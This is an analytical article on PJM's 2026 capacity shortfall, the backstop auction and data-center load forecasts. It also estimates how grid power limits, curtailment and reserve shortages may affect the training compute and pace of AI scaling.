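PJM had intended to take offers from September 30 to October 21. On September 29, FERC issued an order that, according to PJM, "largely accepted" the plan but suspended it for five months. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) describes the order as a partial approval that focused on how PJM would divide the costs.

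PJM filed an amended version on October 29, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) reports. PJM would now take offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and post the results on May 10. It would divide the cost among zones according to the expected growth of their large loads between the summer 2026 peak and 2028/29. PJM bills the utilities and other suppliers that serve customers, but states regulate retail rates, so PJM said the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

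The new schedule leaves just over a year between the results and the start of the delivery year in June 2028. That is enough time to complete some batteries and upgrades, but probably not to build a large gas plant that is still being planned. Much of the capacity may therefore arrive after the year whose shortfall PJM is trying to fill.

PJM will recalculate the amount before it buys. At the maximum average price, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years, so an inflated forecast could be expensive for years.

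### How data centers enter the forecast

PJM forecasts ordinary demand with statistical models that use weather, the economy and trends in appliances and electric vehicles. It adds most new data centers to the forecast separately. PJM has no queue that large loads must join, so it depends on utilities to report the ones they expect. On September 29, 2026, twelve utilities presented their large-load requests for the next forecast, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

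PJM tightened its checks on new loads this year. To count as "firm", a new load must be at least 50 MW and be backed by a financial commitment. It also needs at least one of an obligation to take electric service, a construction commitment or a long-term supply commitment. PJM includes firm loads in the forecasts it uses for capacity auctions and may leave out the rest. Utilities must ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere, and must give their retail regulators a chance to comment. PJM also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to make an independent forecast, which combines estimates for individual sites with broader economic trends.

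These rules should remove many speculative projects, but they do less to show how much power a real data center will draw in its first years. The check for duplicates also depends on developers answering honestly.

The latest revisions could almost eliminate the backstop purchase. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said it could fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. PJM's own factor gives a sense of the cut this implies:

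(6,831 − 630) ÷ 0.9401 ≈ 6,600 MW

That is 4% of the forecast peak, but about two-thirds of the growth PJM had forecast between 2026 and 2028/29. With that much less load, the same plants would give a reserve margin of about 19.5%. The actual revision could be smaller if Jefferies also subtracted private contracts. Each 1% change in the peak load forecast changes the shortfall by about 1,560 MW, or 23%.

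With 6,600 MW less load, customers would still have paid the $325 cap. The July auction would have bought about 99.6% of the requirement, and the demand curve at that point gives a price of about $490. If owners had made the same offers, the forecast would have had to be about 5% lower for the price to fall below the cap.

A study by Synapse Energy Economics for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, published on September 14, 2026, shows how much worse the outcome could be if demand does arrive. Synapse simulated three scenarios and compared the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) in each with PJM's standard of 0.1 days a year.

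| Scenario | Assumptions | LOLE in 2030 (days a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No New Data Centers | No additional data centers | Below 0.1 |
| Reference | PJM's 2026 load forecast, no new policies, gradually improving supply | 0.59 |
| High Load and Low Supply | More data centers and constrained supply | 13.20 |

PJM meets its standard in the scenario without new data centers, despite its retirements and slow construction, but misses it every year from 2027 to 2030 in the other two scenarios. This is good evidence that new data centers account for the projected shortage.

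The worst case, with more than 13 shortfall days, assumes that data centers across PJM add over 200 terawatt-hours of annual demand between 2029 and 2030. That is more than all of Pennsylvania used in 2025, and is equivalent to about 23 GW running around the clock. By comparison, PJM forecasts that its summer peak will rise by 27 GW from all causes over the four years from 2026 to 2030. The 13-day figure is therefore useful as a stress test, but the reference case is a better guide to what PJM expects. The reference case uses PJM's January 2026 forecast, so it would improve if utilities' recent cuts hold up.

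### The fight over the December 2026 auction

PJM scheduled its next main auction, which covers 2029/30, for December 9, 2026, and had not held it by December 5. Consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC in late November to postpone the auction, after PJM's board refused. FERC had not announced a decision as of December 2, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

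The advocates argue that households could pay billions of dollars to reserve capacity for data centers that may never open. They want a separate auction in which data center companies pay for the capacity they need, and they warn that FERC may be unable to reverse the results of the base auction once it has run. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the market monitor also called for a delay. Bowring proposes that data centers contract for their own generation where they can, and that PJM buy capacity for the others under 15-year contracts.

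PJM's lawyers told FERC that this change was too sweeping to settle in an emergency proceeding less than two weeks before the auction. Paula Conboy, who chairs PJM's board, wrote that a late postponement would disrupt the market and pointed to the price cap as a safeguard for customers. She also warned that removing data centers from the forecast could lead PJM to buy less capacity and weaken reliability. That risk is serious if the data centers connect anyway and no separate auction has bought capacity for them.

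The advocates have a good answer on timing, since a delay would still leave up to two and a half years before the delivery year, more than PJM had for its last two auctions. A delay could also let PJM use its next load forecast, due in January 2027, the first to reflect the tighter checks. But a better forecast would save customers money only if it lowered demand enough to bring the price below the cap. A separate auction could shift costs to data centers even if their forecasts prove accurate.

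## What power constraints imply for forecasts of AI scaling

Some forecasters expect electricity to be the first hard limit on AI growth, and PJM's shortfalls seem to support them. The strength of that support depends on how much power it takes to train a model and how a reserve shortage affects a data center.

### From training compute to gigawatts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Dividing it by the operations one chip completes during the run gives the number of chips, and multiplying by each chip's power needs gives the total:

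power = training compute ÷ (training time × chip speed × utilization) × watts per chip

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Watts per chip includes cooling, networking and the rest of the server.

Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilization, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The run therefore needs about 2.9 million chips. At 1,400 W each, they draw about 4 GW. A run of 10²⁶ operations over the same 100 days needs a hundredth as much power, or about 40 MW.

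These assumptions are close to those of a real run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips over 72 days, according to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI. Those numbers imply 40% utilization. Epoch AI assumes more power per chip, 1,700 W, or 27 MW for the whole cluster.

The H100 is now an old chip. By Nvidia's specifications, a GB200 rack holds 72 of the newer Blackwell chips and draws about 120 kW. Each chip is rated at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Adding a fifth to the rack's power for cooling and other overhead gives about 2,000 W per chip.

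| Chip and number format | Operations a second | Watts per chip | Power for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power for 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative chip | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1,400 | 40 MW | 4.1 GW |
| H100, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1,700 | 49 MW | 4.9 GW |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2,000 | 23 MW | 2.3 GW |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2,000 | 12 MW | 1.2 GW |

All four rows assume 100 days and 40% utilization, which may be optimistic for 8-bit training. The number format matters even more for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov puts their 8-bit speed at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed.

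In PJM, a data center that draws 4 GW around the clock adds about 3.8 GW to the UCAP requirement (4 × 0.9401, the factor for 2028/29), more than half the shortfall in the July 2026 auction. A 40 MW site adds 38 MW, or about 0.6% of the shortfall. The training run lasts only 100 days, but the requirement covers the whole delivery year, and an owner who has paid for the chips will want to use them for other work after the run.

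### Power as a ceiling in AI forecasts

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest training run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 5,000 times as many as Llama 3.1 used. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24, so power would need to grow only about 200-fold, to 6 GW.

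Epoch AI assumed that US data center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty, the estimate ranged from 2 to 45 GW. Epoch AI concluded that the scaling trend could probably continue to 2030, and that power would limit it first, followed by chip manufacturing.

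This calculation does not include reserve margins. Its supply estimate comes mostly from forecasts of data-center growth, and those forecasts soon rose. EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, worked with Epoch AI on *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). According to S&P Global, it found that training runs would probably need gigawatts by 2028, with further growth less certain. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites an Epoch AI projection that US AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, well above the 30 GW that the 2024 study had allowed. Horton adds that the same pace would require 500 GW by 2035, more than all US customers use today. That is a good reason to doubt that the trend will last until 2035, but it is weak evidence about 2028.

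A limit on power delays scaling by an amount that is fairly simple to estimate. If training compute quadruples every year, a run half the planned size is six months behind the trend. If the developer in Epoch AI's 2030 scenario had only 1 GW instead of 6 GW, the largest run would be about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 1.3 years behind the trend. The delay would keep growing if power stayed fixed at 1 GW, because better chips alone would not quadruple compute each year.

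### Blocked, late or somewhere else

Many analysts think power already limits AI scaling. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned the grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. Data centers wait for grid studies and new power lines, and gas turbines and large transformers have long order backlogs.

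The largest estimate of the gap comes from Morgan Stanley. *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says the bank expects US data centers to need 97 GW by 2028 and to be 70 GW short. Gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear power at the data centers would reduce the gap to 33 GW. But this gap is the difference between the power developers plan to use and the power they can find, and PJM's forecast cuts show how unreliable such plans can be. The same article reports 69.6 GW of US data center projects under construction and 276.3 GW more planned, against 49.2 GW operating. Many of the planned sites will never open, whether or not they can get a grid connection.

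The opposing view is that power constraints delay or move projects more than they stop them. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to new sites. Epoch AI's essay *Is Almost Everyone Wrong About America's AI Power Problem?* (2025) argued that AI companies would find a way to power their chips because they could afford expensive electricity. Companies can also split a large training run among several grids. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the simplest version for a 10 GW case. Each data center processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model should change, then the sites combine their results before the next step. The sites need very fast links between them, but no single utility has to supply all 10 GW.

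Spending also shows no sign of stopping so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and the total is growing fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Some of that spending could reflect higher prices for scarce chips, so it is weaker evidence than a count of working chips. Physical construction lags far behind the announcements. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026, compared with more than 9 GW projected for 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

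Power constraints seem likely to mostly delay AI scaling over the next two or three years. That is less reassuring for the 2030s, when the projected growth would require building whole power systems and a delay of a few years would substantially change many AI forecasts.

### What a reserve shortage does to a data center

A shortage of reserves could slow AI by interrupting data centers, making their power more expensive, or keeping them from connecting to the grid.

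Interruptions would reduce computing time very little. NERC's simulation of PJM in 2029 shows about ten shortfall hours. If PJM switched off a data center for all ten, the site would be offline for 0.1% of the year. Even in Synapse's stress test, which shows 13.2 shortfall days in 2030, data centers switched off for all of those days would be offline for 3.6% of the year. Developers save a model's state regularly during training, so an interrupted run can resume from the last save, losing the work done since then.

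The price of capacity matters little too. A 1 GW data center needs about 940 MW of UCAP, which costs about $110 million a year at the auction's cap of $325 per megawatt-day. According to Gillett, Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 GW and cost well over $40 billion, which works out to more than $33 billion per gigawatt. A year of capacity costs about 0.3% as much as building the data center. PJM simulated a price of $555 without the cap, which would raise the annual bill to $190 million, still under 0.6% of the construction cost.

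Delay is much more expensive than capacity. 刘 reports an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that each quarter's delay to a 1 GW data center loses about $10 billion in revenue. That is about $110 million a day, so one day's delay costs as much as a year of capacity. The estimate may overstate the loss, because Huang sells the chips and has reason to stress the value of running them, and because lost revenue is more than lost profit. But even if the true loss were only a tenth as large, a year of capacity would cost no more than ten days of delay.

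Scaling forecasts therefore depend on when data centers connect to the grid, which a reserve shortage does not directly determine. A site can wait years for a transformer even where reserves are ample, and some sites connect on time where reserves are short. Shortages affect connection dates mostly through politics. When capacity prices rise for households, governors and regulators demand that data centers pay more, bring their own power or accept curtailment, and the resulting rules can determine which projects go ahead and when.

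### Connecting on condition of curtailment

The cheapest way to handle a shortage may be to stop using power while it lasts. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University calculated how much new customers would have to cut their use to keep total demand below past seasonal peaks. They took hourly demand in 22 areas that together cover about 95% of the US peak and added a constant new load to each.

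| Share of annual energy the new load gives up | New load the areas could accept | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1.0% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

PJM had the most room of any area, with 18 GW at the 0.5% level. That is more than the combined load of four of the 4 GW training sites above.

The cost of curtailment depends on the value of an hour of computing. Spreading $33 billion over an assumed five-year life gives $6.6 billion a year, so a 0.5% loss wastes about $33 million of equipment time, less than a third of the annual capacity bill. At Huang's revenue figure, the same loss is worth $200 million. An owner who believed that figure would rather buy the capacity if any were available, but would still accept curtailment to open a few months sooner.

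The study leaves out transmission limits, and it compares demand with past peaks instead of the capacity available at the time. In October, when many plants are shut for maintenance, a grid may not be able to supply anything near its January peak. Cuts in demand that average two hours are also a poor guide to a long winter emergency. The 76 GW figure is therefore better as evidence that the grid has a lot of unused capacity than as an estimate of how much load planners could safely connect.

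Under PJM's version, known as "connect and manage", a large load that has not brought its own capacity could connect without waiting for new plants, but PJM could order it to cut its use before other customers in a shortage. *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (Howland, 2026) reports that the board's July 2026 plans for curtailing data centers need FERC approval, and that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected FERC's response to influence how quickly data centers open. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes the curtailment rules as part of a package that also includes changes to how projects connect.

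If PJM could fully switch off a 4 GW site and left it out of the capacity requirement, the site would add nothing to the shortfall, rather than 3.8 GW. As in Texas, the published reserve margin would look healthier while the data center bore the risk. The arrangement fails if operators can't enforce the cuts, or if so many sites connect this way that the cuts become long and frequent. It also doesn't help a site that is waiting for a line or a transformer.

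### Batteries, on-site plants and other places

A battery lets a data center keep computing through a short cut in grid power. Four hours of storage for a 1 GW site is 4 GWh, which would cost about $1 billion at an assumed $250 per kWh, or 3% of the site's cost. Storage for a full day would cost $6 billion and still might not be enough in a long cold spell.

On-site generation can avoid the wait for a grid connection, but it adds cost. Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Developers now accept expensive, inefficient generators if they arrive early. Some are converting engines from retired aircraft into generators, which can get a data center running in about two years. 刘 reports that xAI has installed eight of these in Mississippi.

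A data center with no grid connection also has to provide its own reserves. Suppose it needs 1 GW and buys 100 MW generators that each fail one day in ten, like those in the five-plant system. If it bought ten, all of them would be working only 35% of the time. Meeting the one-day-in-ten-years standard would take 17, a reserve margin of 70%. But a computing site may not need that standard. With 14 generators, it would fall short on about three days a year, usually by the output of one generator, and could slow some of its chips until the repair. A grid that serves homes and hospitals has much less freedom to cut demand.

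On-site gas plants need pipelines, which also require permits. After local regulators blocked permits for a gas pipeline to a large data center in New Mexico, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice in September 2026, stating that events beyond its control may excuse it from the contract. Oracle will delay its payments if the site does not open on time in 2028.

Developers can move projects to avoid power constraints, but they may face similar delays elsewhere. New US sites are concentrated in Texas, West Virginia, Ohio, Utah and Pennsylvania, and three of those states are wholly or mostly in PJM. Abroad, the Gulf states offer energy and capital, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that US projects move faster than those in most other countries. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. A company that leaves the country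 to avoid a two-year wait could easily face an equal delay abroad. A move abroad reduces the US share of AI computing, but it may make little difference to a forecast of when someone will train a model of a given size.

### Training, research and customers

A forecast that infers the size of the largest training run directly from gigawatts also ignores the other ways AI companies use power. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Companies can spread inference over many small sites. During a power shortage, they can pause a training run, but inference customers expect immediate answers, so companies have to send their requests to another region or turn them away.

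New figures from Anthropic further weaken the link between power and training. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) identifies algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of each operation, as the dominant source of recent gains in capability.

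By the calculation above, a run of that size needs between 12 and 49 MW for 100 days, and no plausible reserve shortage in PJM would prevent it. The run is also a small part of the computing Anthropic buys. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations on the illustrative chip would cost about $140 million, while the company was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them. That would still take less than 150 MW. Pretraining compute also doesn't account for all progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but scored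 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because later training improved them.

Compute remains important even as methods improve, because researchers need chips to find better ones. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also called it an important foundation, but expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small runs and more in large ones, so a company short of power might gain less from the same idea.

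A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With labor unchanged, halving research compute slows progress by 27%, and a 10% cut slows it by about 5%. The exponents are rough, and the formula probably understates the loss, because AI systems now do some of the labor and also need chips.

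In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a policy capping research on AI capabilities at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in such research, so the cap removes about three-quarters of its research compute. Late grid connections in PJM would probably take away far less, and a company could protect its research by serving fewer customers. That choice would be costly, since demand for AI output already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). A power shortage might therefore raise prices and tighten usage limits well before it slowed research on new models.
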